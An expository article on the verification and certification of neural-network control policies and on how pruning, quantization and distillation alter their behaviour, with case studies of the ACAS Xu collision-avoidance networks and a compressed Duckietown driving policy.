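# Certifying neural-network control policies, and what must be shown before a compressed one is deployed

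## Why a trained policy comes without a guarantee

A control policy is a rule that determines a machine's next action from its sensor readings. Engineers have long derived such rules from equations of motion or written them by hand. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks, called policy networks, to take the observed state of a system and return the next action. They have used these networks to race drones, drive simulated vehicles through a model town and compute the ankle angle of a powered prosthetic leg.

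Policy networks often perform well on average, but training does not prove how the machine will behave in every situation it may meet. Whoever has to approve an aircraft or a surgical robot must answer for the unusual situations too. The onboard computer is also often too small to run the trained policy, so engineers compress the network into a smaller one, which may behave differently.

### States, actions and the closed loop

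The state is the list of quantities that describe a system at one moment. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using twelve numbers for its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The action is what the controller sends to the machine, here the thrust of each rotor, and the policy issues a new one 50 or 100 times a second. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to each step, which might be high when the drone nears its target and low when it strays or tumbles.

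Each action changes the state, and the changed state becomes the next input to the policy. Engineers call this a closed loop. In contrast, when a network labels photographs, a wrong label has no effect on which picture comes next.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates claims about a single decision from claims about a whole trajectory. "With an obstacle straight ahead, the network never selects forward" is an open-loop property, which concerns a single decision. Checking a closed-loop property, such as "From any of these starting positions, the robot never hits the obstacle", requires a description of how the robot moves as well as the network itself.

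### How training and compression produce the network

Reinforcement learning is organised trial and error, usually in a simulator. The algorithm runs the current policy, records the rewards, adjusts the network's weights so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and repeats. The quantity it tries to maximise is typically

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

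where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $H$ for the number of steps in a run, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, and $R$ for the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over starting states and disturbances. For a realistic machine nobody can compute that average exactly, so the algorithm uses the mean of a finite batch of runs.

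Imitation learning needs no hand-written reward. An algorithm trains the network on recordings of an expert, which may be a person or another controller. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits the network to pairs of states and actions, as one would fit a classifier to labelled pictures.

A trained policy is often too large for the computer it must run on. Cao and colleagues mention racing drones that carry an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a module with gigabytes of memory that draws up to 15 watts. The microcontrollers in cheaper or smaller machines have kilobytes of memory and a power budget in milliwatts. Fully connecting two layers of 512 units takes 262,144 weights, or about a megabyte at the usual four bytes each. Cars have similar constraints because the cost of the vehicle sets the memory, power and heat limits of its computers, as Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) note in *A Closed-Loop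 Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*.

Engineers have three standard ways to shrink a network. Pruning removes weights or whole units from a trained network. Quantization uses fewer bits to store the network's numbers and compute with them, for example as 8-bit integers. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Here, "the original policy" means the policy before shrinking, and "the compressed policy" means the smaller one made for deployment.

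A guarantee established for the original policy does not cover a compressed version. The properties may still hold, but nobody has shown that they do. Cao and colleagues put this less exactly when they say that later compression "inherently invalidates" the properties established for the uncompressed model. They avoid the problem by searching for tiny networks from the start, and their policies occupy between 0.5 and 7.5 kilobytes.

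### Verification and certification

Verification here means a mathematical proof, usually done by computer, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Certification is the formal acceptance by an authority or assessor that a product meets its safety requirements. An authority may certify a product based on tests and design reviews, without such a proof. It may also refuse to certify an aircraft whose network has been verified, because the proven property may be the wrong one or the rest of the aircraft may be unsafe.

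An assurance case usually links the two. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes it as a set of claims about a system, justified by an argument that rests on evidence. A proof about a network can be one item of evidence in such a case, and so can a set of simulations.

### The argument from missing guarantees

The reasons for distrusting a trained policy, which authors usually give in scattered form, fit into four premises:

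1. Training optimises an average over sampled situations.
2. No written requirement stands behind any individual weight.
3. A small change in the input can change the action.
4. In a closed loop, an error at one step alters the inputs at later steps.

The conclusion is that good scores, however many of them, do not bound the worst case.

A policy's average performance can conceal very bad runs. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained by a leading imitation method of the time with the experts they imitated, on simulated walking and hopping tasks. Over 250 runs of each, the imitators produced more runs of very high cost than the experts did, and such runs may correspond to catastrophic failures. A training algorithm can sample difficult scenarios more heavily, as Cao and colleagues do when they train on the hardest ones found so far, but it still works from a finite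 sample.

*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a class of control problems with bounded states, the value reached by training converges in probability to the true optimum as the network and the training sample grow. The result does not establish how far a particular network of fixed size is from the optimum, and two policies of nearly equal value can still behave very differently in a state that seldom occurs.

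In conventional safety-critical software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. With a neural network, the developer instead tries an architecture and a training set, looks at the results and tries again. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes the opacity of machine learning to this experimental way of working. The final weights are those that scored well, and no reviewer can point to the ones that keep the aircraft from turning towards an intruder.

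*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small perturbations of the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, but abrupt changes are not unique to trained networks. Any controller that picks from a short list of actions, such as a household thermostat, must switch somewhere, and near the switching point a tiny change in the input flips the choice. A trained network differs in that nobody decided where its switching points should lie, so there may be an isolated pocket of wrong actions in a region that designers believed to be uniform.

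Feedback makes such pockets dangerous. Irfan and colleagues describe how this happens in a car. A slightly different action slightly changes the camera view, which leads to another action, and the car ends up on a different path. If a deviation grows by 10 per cent at each step, it is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every time step and still violate a safety requirement over a long run.

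*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the effect can be severe for imitation learning, even in systems where disturbances die away exponentially on their own. A smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert can make errors in operation that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

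The recordings are compatible with two different pairs of machine and expert, so they don't determine which pair is real. A policy that copies the expert well enough to fit the data will destabilise one of the two machines, and small errors will then compound.

The result applies only to learners that cannot query the expert or experiment with the machine, and that do not know the machine's dynamics. Sufficiently varied expert data remove the problem. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid the lower bound, and they did better in simulation. Distillation is a form of imitation, but an engineer who compresses a policy can usually query the original and run the student in a simulator, so the theorem does not apply directly. It still shows that a close match on recorded data is weak evidence of how a policy will behave in operation.

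Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) state in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that performance in Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs many randomly drawn encounters, does not guarantee safe actions in all scenarios. Enough runs can support a claim about how often failure occurs, provided that the draws resemble real use, but they do not establish that the policy is safe in every case.

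### What "black box" can mean

An obvious reply to calling a trained network "opaque" is that everything in it can be inspected. Irfan and colleagues' original driving policy consists of 73,986 numbers, which anyone with the file can print. With its weights fixed and random sampling switched off, such a network is also deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output through a known sequence of multiplications and additions. Very little ordinary software of any size can be tested exhaustively, so the contrast in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* between networks and exhaustively testable "deterministic software" seems misplaced.

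A trained policy is a black box in two senses, although engineers can inspect its contents. First, nobody can trace a behaviour of the network to a requirement, or a weight to a purpose. Second, an engineer can find the action for one state by running the network once, but has to search to find which actions the network can produce anywhere in a range of states, and the effort of an exact search can grow steeply with the size of the network.

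The reply still has force, because verification depends on full access to the weights. With that access, a prover can work through all of a network's arithmetic. In this respect a policy network is easier to verify than a human pilot, since no one can prove anything about a pilot's decisions this way.

### Guarantees that hold only relative to a model

Another reply is that engineers' proofs for classical controllers are conditional. Critics of neural networks often use these controllers as the standard of comparison.

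Dynamic programming is the clearest case. The designer divides the world into states, and for every state $s$ and action $a$ writes down the probability $T(s,a,s')$ of landing in each next state $s'$. A computer then repeats the following update until the values stop changing:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in each state is the one with the highest value in the finished table. This kind of calculation produces lookup tables for aircraft collision avoidance, including the table behind ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft that appears throughout the literature on network verification.

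Katz and colleagues illustrate the setting with a slippery floor that has a pit in the middle. An agent that tries to step up has a 70 per cent chance of moving up and a 10 per cent chance of sliding in each of the other three directions. A similar calculation then gives the probability of ending in the pit from every starting point. If the real floor is more slippery, these probabilities will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The table also maximises an expected reward, which is an average, so an optimal table can still allow a rare disaster even when the model is accurate, unless the designer has made the penalty for disaster large enough.

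Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs for the worst case, assumes that disturbances stay within a stated bound. Its proofs commonly use a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy. If this quantity shrinks along every path the system can take, the system settles. The proof holds for every disturbance within the bound, but not for larger ones. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, consider worst-case design suitable when engineers can establish such bounds with enough certainty, when the bounds do not change unexpectedly, and when the resulting policy is not too cautious to use.

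A network can even inherit a guarantee of this type. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) compute the set of actions at each state that make the Lyapunov function shrink fast enough under the worst permitted disturbance, then replace the network's proposed action with the nearest action in that set. The combined controller is provably stable under the same conditions as the classical controller they started from, and it performed better on average on their test problems.

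All sides thus depend on a model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this dependence the theme of *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. In autonomous vehicles, they add, a learned perception system builds the model while the vehicle moves, and in their view nobody can assure the model's accuracy. A collision-avoidance table at least has a written model that an expert can criticise line by line.

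Training alone does not guarantee how a policy will behave, and an average score is no substitute for a guarantee. To get one, someone has to specify the property to be proved and the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system may act and for which its safety is claimed. For a closed-loop property, they also have to supply a model of the machine and its surroundings. They then have to prove the property for the exact network that will run on the device.

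A table makes part of verification easy because each cell already contains its action. With a network, the verifier must first establish which actions can occur in each region. A network therefore takes more work to verify and its actions are harder to trace, but that is no reason to think proof is impossible.

### Where an error is costly

The same few applications recur as motivation for this research. Santara and colleagues name robotic surgery and autonomous driving, and Katz and colleagues name driving and aircraft collision avoidance. The applications named in an introduction are seldom the ones used in the experiments. Santara and colleagues, for example, tested their method on simulated walkers and a simulated arm.

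In surgery, a wrong movement can cut a vessel or a nerve, and no later correction undoes the injury. Patients also differ in anatomy, so a policy will regularly operate on patients unlike those in its training data.

Each kind of dangerous event is rare in open traffic, but there are very many kinds, from a fallen load to a child behind a parked van. A policy can therefore drive for a long time without encountering one that it handles badly.

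The air traffic work of Katz and colleagues concerns collision avoidance on board the aircraft, not control from the ground. A single mid-air collision can kill everyone in two aircraft, so even a handful of failures in a very large number of flights would be unacceptable.

Heavy mobile robots and people may share a warehouse floor, and a worker can step out from behind a shelf with little warning. An emergency stop is often available, but it helps only if the robot detects the person in time and braking does not topple its load.

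Assistive robots work even closer to people. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) concerns a prosthetic lower leg, where an abrupt change in the commanded ankle angle acts directly on the wearer.

Authors often call such applications risk-sensitive, meaning that the whole distribution of outcomes matters, especially its bad end, and not just the average. Suppose one policy loses 1 unit on every run, while another loses nothing on 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 units on the remaining run. Both lose 1 unit on average. Wang and Chapman would call an assessor who is indifferent between them risk-neutral. A worst-case assessor compares 1 with 1,000. A risk-averse assessor falls in between, for example by averaging over only the worst 1 per cent of runs, which gives 1 for the steady policy and 100 for the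 other.

This last measure is called conditional value at risk. Santara and colleagues added it to the training objective, using the worst 10 per cent of runs, and obtained policies with a smaller tail of severe failures. This is an improvement in training, but an assessor still cannot tell from it how bad the worst run can be.

### Three positions on what to require

Researchers draw different practical conclusions from the missing guarantee, and three positions recur.

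The strictest approach is to demand proof. Marzari and colleagues consider formal verification essential for safety-critical uses because testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. In the prosthesis work, a small-scale example, Majd and colleagues write a limit on the ankle command as a formal constraint, then solve an optimisation problem that alters the weights of one layer until the constraint holds on a set of problem inputs. A verifier searches the surrounding region for further violations, which are added to the next round of repair. If the loop ends, the constraint holds throughout the chosen region.

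A proof covers only what someone thought to write down. The more ambitious "Guaranteed Safe AI" programme would extend proofs to AI systems in general, but Bloomfield and Rushby regard it as speculative in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

A more permissive position is that statistical evidence can form part of an assurance case. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, express assurance as a probability, the confidence that the whole system has a required property, and apply the idea to an autonomous aviation system. Cao and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for the policy itself. The user chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in advance, and the method certifies, with confidence at least $1-\delta$, that the probability that a run breaks a safety constraint or misses the promised performance is at most $\varepsilon$.

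The statement is precise, but it applies only to starting states and disturbances drawn from the simulator's distribution, where sensor noise had a standard deviation of 5 per cent. Those who demand proof mostly dispute whether that distribution resembles the real world and whether any $\varepsilon$ above zero is acceptable for the harm in question.

The remaining position is to keep the network out of the safety function. Bloomfield and Rushby, its most persistent advocates, would let the network propose actions and have simpler, conventionally engineered components guard it, so that safety depends on those components. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has drifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and urge a shift back.

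Using a guard is attractive where it can rely on a few trustworthy measurements, such as the distance and closing speed of another aircraft. It is much harder where the guard needs a camera and a learned perception system to detect what is in front of the vehicle, because the safety function then depends again on a learned component that nobody can assure.

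## Compressing a policy and checking what it loses

Engineers can prune, quantize or distil a policy, and they often do all three in turn. The choices they make in each method affect the network's behaviour as well as its size. The easiest check is to compare the compressed policy's outputs with the original's. Experiments with simulated aircraft, small vehicles and robot arms show that this comparison can miss a real loss of performance or suggest one that didn't happen, so engineers also have to run the compressed policy in closed loop.

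### Pruning

Unstructured pruning compresses a network by setting individual weights to zero. It can remove a large share of the weights, but the zeros are scattered, so ordinary hardware gains little speed unless the software stores the weights in a sparse format, which has its own overhead. Structured pruning removes whole units, along with every weight leading into or out of them. This leaves a smaller network of the ordinary kind, which runs faster on ordinary hardware.

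The next choice is how to rank the candidates for removal. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero. Irfan and colleagues rank each hidden unit by the combined size of its incoming and outgoing weights plus the size of its bias, the constant added to its input. These scores take little computation, but they measure how strongly a unit is connected, and a weakly connected unit may still matter in rare situations.

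The engineer also chooses how much to prune at each step. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, removed 2 per cent of an ACAS Xu network's connections at a time and retrained the rest after each cut. By the time 60 per cent of the connections were gone, the error in the scores and the share of states with a changed advisory had both doubled, whereas earlier work on image recognition had removed 90 per cent without harm. The changes were scattered across the range of encounters, because a weight in an early layer influences everything after it, so inspecting a few familiar encounters after pruning would not have been enough.

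Retraining makes it harder to compare pruned versions of a policy. *AutoPruner* (2026) describes a method that deletes whole layers from large robot models. It reports success rates before retraining of 85.8 per cent after deleting one set of eight layers and 13.8 per cent after deleting a different set. It also reports that the better version before retraining is not necessarily better afterwards.

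### Quantization

Quantization replaces each number in the network with the nearest point on a coarse scale. Lam, Chitlangia and colleagues (2019), in *QuaRL*, use the standard scheme with evenly spaced points:

$$\delta=\frac{|\min(W,0)|+|\max(W,0)|}{2^{n}},\qquad Q_n(W)=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{W}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $W$ stands for a group of weights, $n$ for the number of bits and $\delta$ for the spacing of the scale. The device stores the integer $Q_n(W)$, and multiplying it by $\delta$ gives an approximation of the weight. If the weights run from −1 to 1, eight bits give a spacing of about 0.0078, and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.297. With four bits the spacing is 0.125 and the same weight becomes 0.25.

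A single large weight makes the scale coarser for all the others in its group. If the largest weight were 10 instead of 1, the spacing would be five and a half times as wide. Engineers therefore often use a separate scale for each output of a layer.

Engineers also have to decide whether to quantize the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Quantizing only the weights saves memory, but quantizing the activations too lets the processor work entirely in integers, which can be faster. Activations depend on the input, so many schemes estimate their range beforehand by running the network on sample states, which is called calibration. If an unusual situation later produces a value outside that range, the device replaces it with the nearest limit.

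Post-training quantization converts a network after it has been trained. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would prevent the weights from updating, so the training algorithm uses a slope of 1 instead. A milder option is to convert the weights to 16-bit floating-point numbers, which represent small and large values with similar relative precision.

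### Distillation

In distillation, the engineer collects states, records the output of the original policy (the teacher) for each one, and trains a smaller network (the student) to match those outputs. The engineer has to choose the training states and the loss, which is the formula that scores a mismatch.

The choice of training states matters because the student's mistakes affect which states it reaches later. Engineers can train on any state, including those no recorded run has reached, because the teacher can supply an output for it. The teacher doesn't have to be a network. The best-known compressed policy in aviation came from training a network to reproduce a lookup table.

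### From a lookup table to a network: ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu table describes an encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Dividing these quantities into a grid gives 120 million states. The table holds 600 million scores, one in each state for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a left or right turn at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

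The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores changed smoothly, but it still needed over 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues (2018) put a workable size for existing avionics at less than 120 megabytes. Newer computers could hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the thinned table. One, which they call origami, merges parts of the table that are nearly identical or mirror images of each other. The other trains a network with seven inputs, six hidden layers and five outputs, one score for each advisory. The network has about 600,000 parameters and occupies 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days on a machine with four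 graphics processors.

The choice of loss turned out to be important because a network can have a small squared error, the usual loss for fitting numbers, and still choose a different advisory than the table does. In many states the best two advisories have almost the same score. Suppose the table gives 0.50 to a weak left turn and 0.48 to a weak right turn. A network that outputs 0.485 and 0.495 is wrong by only 0.015 on each, but it gives the right turn the higher score.

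Training the network only to name the best advisory would avoid this problem, but the system needs the scores too. Its sensors are imprecise, so it considers several possible states $s^{(i)}$, gives each a weight $b(s^{(i)})$, and selects the advisory with the highest weighted total:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

Julian and colleagues therefore made the squared error asymmetric, increasing the penalty whenever the network scored the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The increase was four times as large for the best advisory, because every state has one best advisory and four others. The network preserved 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories with the asymmetric loss, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with the plain squared error.

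Over the whole table, the best advisory changed in 2.07 per cent of states, or about 2.5 million (the 2018 paper gives 2.02 per cent). The best two advisories changed in 23.83 per cent of states, because the loss did little to preserve the order of advisories below the best. These figures come from checking one grid state at a time. In flight the system adds up scores from several states, so errors in the lower-ranked scores can also affect which advisory it selects.

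Julian and colleagues then simulated more than 1.5 million encounters, each weighted by its likelihood, to estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The standard definition of an NMAC is two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

| Version | Size | Best advisory changed | NMAC probability | Alert probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
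| Original table | over 2 GB | n/a | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 |
| Origami, least loss | 812.6 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 |
| Origami, more loss | 446.9 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.653 |
| Origami, most loss | 172.7 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.626 |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.531 |

The network's estimated collision risk was about 18 per cent lower than that of the table it had been trained to copy, and it also alerted less often. This is probably because the table uses the nearest grid point, whereas the network's output changes smoothly between grid points. In one simulated encounter, the network issued its first left turn slightly earlier than the table did, which was enough to avoid the collision.

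The 18 per cent improvement is based on few near collisions. If all encounters had equal weight, the two probabilities would correspond to about 232 and 191 of them. The sample is also concentrated on near misses, and Julian and colleagues write that further analysis is needed to show whether the reduction in alerts holds in a broader sample.

### Forty-five smaller networks

The network solved the storage problem but took about 50 times as long to run as the table in the 2018 measurements. The system issues an advisory every second and may have to handle up to 30 other aircraft, which can require running the network hundreds of times in that second. Pruning 60 per cent of the connections would not have made the network fast enough.

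Julian and colleagues instead split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. They trained a small network for each part, with six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. Only one network has to run for any given state, and the array was 3 per cent faster than the table. The total number of parameters hardly changed.

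The first version of the new array was less safe than the table, which the designers had meanwhile revised to stop alerts from ending too early. Over 10 million encounters, the array's estimated probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, about 25 per cent higher than the revised table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. The array also reversed the direction of its advice nearly twice as often as the revised table.

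The researchers traced the problem to two features of the training data. One was a penalty in the table for declaring "clear of conflict" while the aircraft were still on course to pass close together. It created a sudden jump in the scores that a smooth network could not reproduce, and trying to fit the jump made the network less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty before training and added it back to the network's output by formula, which lowered the estimate to 1.564 × 10⁻⁴.

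The other problem came from the asymmetric loss. Designers tune ACAS Xu with adjustments to the scores that are applied while the system runs, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too soon. The loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the next best, so these adjustments did not change the outcome in the way they did with the table. When the researchers included the adjustments in training, the estimate fell to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly below the table's, although reversals were still more frequent than with the table (3.1 per cent against 2.7).

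Much of the research on network verification has used arrays modelled on this one, but the networks are not identical. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes 45 networks with 300 hidden units each, with 50 units per layer instead of the original 45. The simulation results above therefore do not automatically carry over to the networks that researchers have since analysed. Verification researchers later found encounters in which ACAS Xu networks allow a collision.

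### Why agreement with the original is not a guarantee

In the table above, collision risk does not consistently fall as agreement rises. One origami version changed 5.98 per cent of the best advisories and had a lower estimated risk than the version that changed 0.34 per cent, but it issued many more alerts. The percentage counts all disagreements equally, although some are harmless or even helpful and others may cause a collision.

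Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage a given rate of disagreement can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the compressed policy $\hat\pi$ picks a different action from the original policy $\pi^{*}$, averaged over the states that the original visits. Let each of the $T$ steps in a run cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ now stand for the expected total cost. Then

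$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\epsilon$$

The probability of at least one disagreement during a run is at most $T\epsilon$. If the policies never disagree, they produce the same run at the same cost. After a disagreement, the compressed policy may reach states that the original never visits, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every step, for a total of $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\epsilon \times T = T^{2}\epsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this bound is tight, since in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the run's length.

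ACAS Xu issues one advisory per second, so a one-minute encounter has $T=60$. With $\epsilon=0.0207$, the extra cost is at most $60^2\times 0.0207=74.5$. But the total cost of a 60-step run cannot exceed 60, so the bound gives no information. At this rate of disagreement, the bound is uninformative for any run longer than 48 steps.

The first part of the argument applies directly to collisions, so the compressed policy's collision probability can exceed the original's by at most $T\epsilon$. Here that bound is 1.24, which is again uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. An engineer using this bound to show that compression at most doubles a risk of 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ would need a disagreement rate below about 2.6 per million visited states, about 8,000 times lower than the 2.07 per cent here.

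The 2.07 per cent figure counts every state in the table once, whereas $\epsilon$ refers to the states that aircraft actually pass through, so strictly the figure should not be used for $\epsilon$. The true rate could be lower, because much of the grid describes rare geometries. It could also be higher, because disagreements tend to occur at the boundaries between advisories, and an encounter with an alert has to cross such a boundary.

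A better bound is available when the engineer can query the original policy during training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), works in rounds. In each round, the engineer runs the current student, records the states it reaches, and queries the original policy for the action it would take in each one. The engineer then adds these states and actions to the training data and retrains the student on everything collected so far. The student therefore learns how to act in the states its own mistakes lead to.

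For a policy with a disagreement rate of $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger comes within a constant of this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, with $\epsilon$ then standing for the lowest error that a network of the chosen kind can reach on the collected states. If $u=1$, the figures above give an extra cost of 1.24 instead of 74.5. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears. Since $u$ is a maximum, a few states in which a wrong turn cannot be undone are enough to make it large.

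Both bounds count disagreements, which makes sense when there are five possible advisories. A compressed policy that outputs a steering rate will hardly ever match the original exactly, so nearly every step would count as a mistake. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding errors look fairly mild when actions are discrete, and Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different training loss can remove the penalty for long runs. That approach does not carry over to continuous control, where Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially. Steering and speed commands are continuous, so a compressed driving policy is the harder case.

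### A driving policy followed through compression

Irfan and colleagues tested a small driving policy after every stage of compression. Their simulator, Gym-Duckietown, models a miniature town with a camera-equipped robot car. Separate software converts the camera images into 29 numbers that describe the lane, any pedestrian, any stop sign and the car's own movement. The policy network uses these to set a forward speed and a rate of turn. They compressed only the policy network, from two hidden layers of 256 units to two of 64, which cut it from 73,986 parameters to 6,210.

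The car had five tasks. C0 is lane following on a small loop, and C1 is the same on a larger loop. C2 adds crossing pedestrians. C3 replaces the pedestrians with a stop sign, where the car must stop, wait and drive on. C4 combines the stop sign with pedestrians. Ten versions of the policy each drove every task from the same eight random starting seeds, for 400 episodes in all.

To pass a task, a version had to pass every check on a list that included collisions, lane keeping, stopping and restarting. It also could not do worse than the original policy by more than a set margin, so that the researchers would not blame compression for faults the original already had. They fixed all the thresholds before seeing any results.

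| Version | How the researchers made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Original policy, 32-bit | Reference |
| A1 | Pruned | Fails all five tasks |
| A2 | Pruned, then distilled on C4 states | Fails C0, C1 and C2 |
| A3 | Pruned, then distilled on states from all tasks | Passes all five |
| A4 | Original converted to 8 bits | Passes all five |
| A5 | Pruned, then converted to 8 bits | Fails all five |
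| A6 | A3 converted to 8 bits | Fails C3 and C4 |
| A7 | A2 converted to 8 bits, then retrained on C4 states | Fails C0, C1 and C2 |
| A8 | A3 retrained with 8-bit rounding | Fails C3 and C4 |
| A9 | A3 converted to 16 bits | Passes all five |

Pruning alone severely impaired driving. The pruned policy, A1, completed three of eight episodes on each of the two lane-following tasks and none of the episodes with pedestrians, and it ran the stop line in every C3 episode.

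Distillation repaired the damage from compression only on tasks that its training states covered. A2 and A3 had the same teacher, loss and training budget. A2 was trained on states from C4, the hardest task, and completed every episode of C3 and C4. It completed no episodes of C0, C1 or C2, although C1 and C2 use the same loop as C4, and it could not follow an empty lane. A3 was trained on 62,176 states from all five tasks and passed every one. Training on the hardest task therefore does not guarantee that a compressed policy can complete the easier ones.

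The two 8-bit versions of A3 (A6 and A8) then failed at the stop line in ways that A3 itself did not. A6 stopped correctly about 0.2 metres before the line but never moved again, and it completed three of eight C3 episodes. A8 drove through the line in four of eight C3 episodes and seven of eight C4 episodes.

Irfan and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have established, that stopping and restarting takes the policy across a sharp boundary where a small error can flip the outcome, while lane keeping tolerates small errors because the car can keep correcting them. The network's design may also contribute to the freeze. Two of its 29 inputs are the previous speed and turn commands, so a stationary car that has just received a zero command gives the network nearly the same input again.

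The speed gains were modest in this case. The 8-bit network took 12.9 microseconds per decision, against 19.4 for the 32-bit version, but its file was larger because describing the quantized network took more space than was saved on its few weights. The 16-bit version halved parameter memory but ran 26 per cent slower because the test computer had no native support for that format. Image processing used most of the computing time anyway, so shrinking the policy network could not have made the whole system much faster.

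### What a similarity test would have accepted

Irfan and colleagues also measured how closely each version reproduced the original's actions, in part by checking whether it ranked situations in the same order as the original, from sharpest left turn to sharpest right. They conclude that a test based on similarity alone would have rated A8, which runs stop lines, above A6, which waits forever, although running stop lines is more dangerous. A4 would have failed the same test, even though it drove all five tasks successfully.

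Their claim that action similarity "predicted none of this in either direction" goes further than their data. A3 passed every similarity check and every task. For A6, the ranking measure stayed above its threshold on C0, C1 and C2 and dropped below it on C3 and C4, exactly where the car froze. Similarity can thus point to a problem but cannot show how serious it is, and a good score does not establish that the car is safe.

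The evidence comes from only one small policy, one simulator and one set of compression tools. A policy could complete all eight episodes of a task without failure and still have a considerable failure rate. The researchers think quantization error may behave differently in larger networks. Their practical advice, which does not depend on the exact numbers, is to test after every stage, treat the choice of distillation states as a safety decision, and include situations in which the vehicle must stop and start again.

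### Earlier evidence that policies tolerate low precision

These failures seem to contradict an earlier result from Lam and colleagues, who quantized policies for Atari games and simulated control tasks and concluded that 8 bits suffice "without degrading reward". With quantization-aware training, performance generally held down to 5 or 6 bits. The researchers suggest that policies are robust to rounding because training often adds random noise for exploration, and rounding resembles a little more noise.

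Their results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. On average, post-training quantization changed the reward by 2 to 5 per cent, but some individual scores changed far more. One policy's score in the game Breakout fell from 214 to 78, while the same method raised another policy's score in Ms. Pac-Man from 1,433 to 2,024.

The drone test is closer to a real deployment. Lam and colleagues trained three networks to fly a drone to a target and ran them on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Converting the networks to 8 bits caused large drops in their success rates, from 60 to 45 per cent, from 74 to 60 and from 86 to 75.

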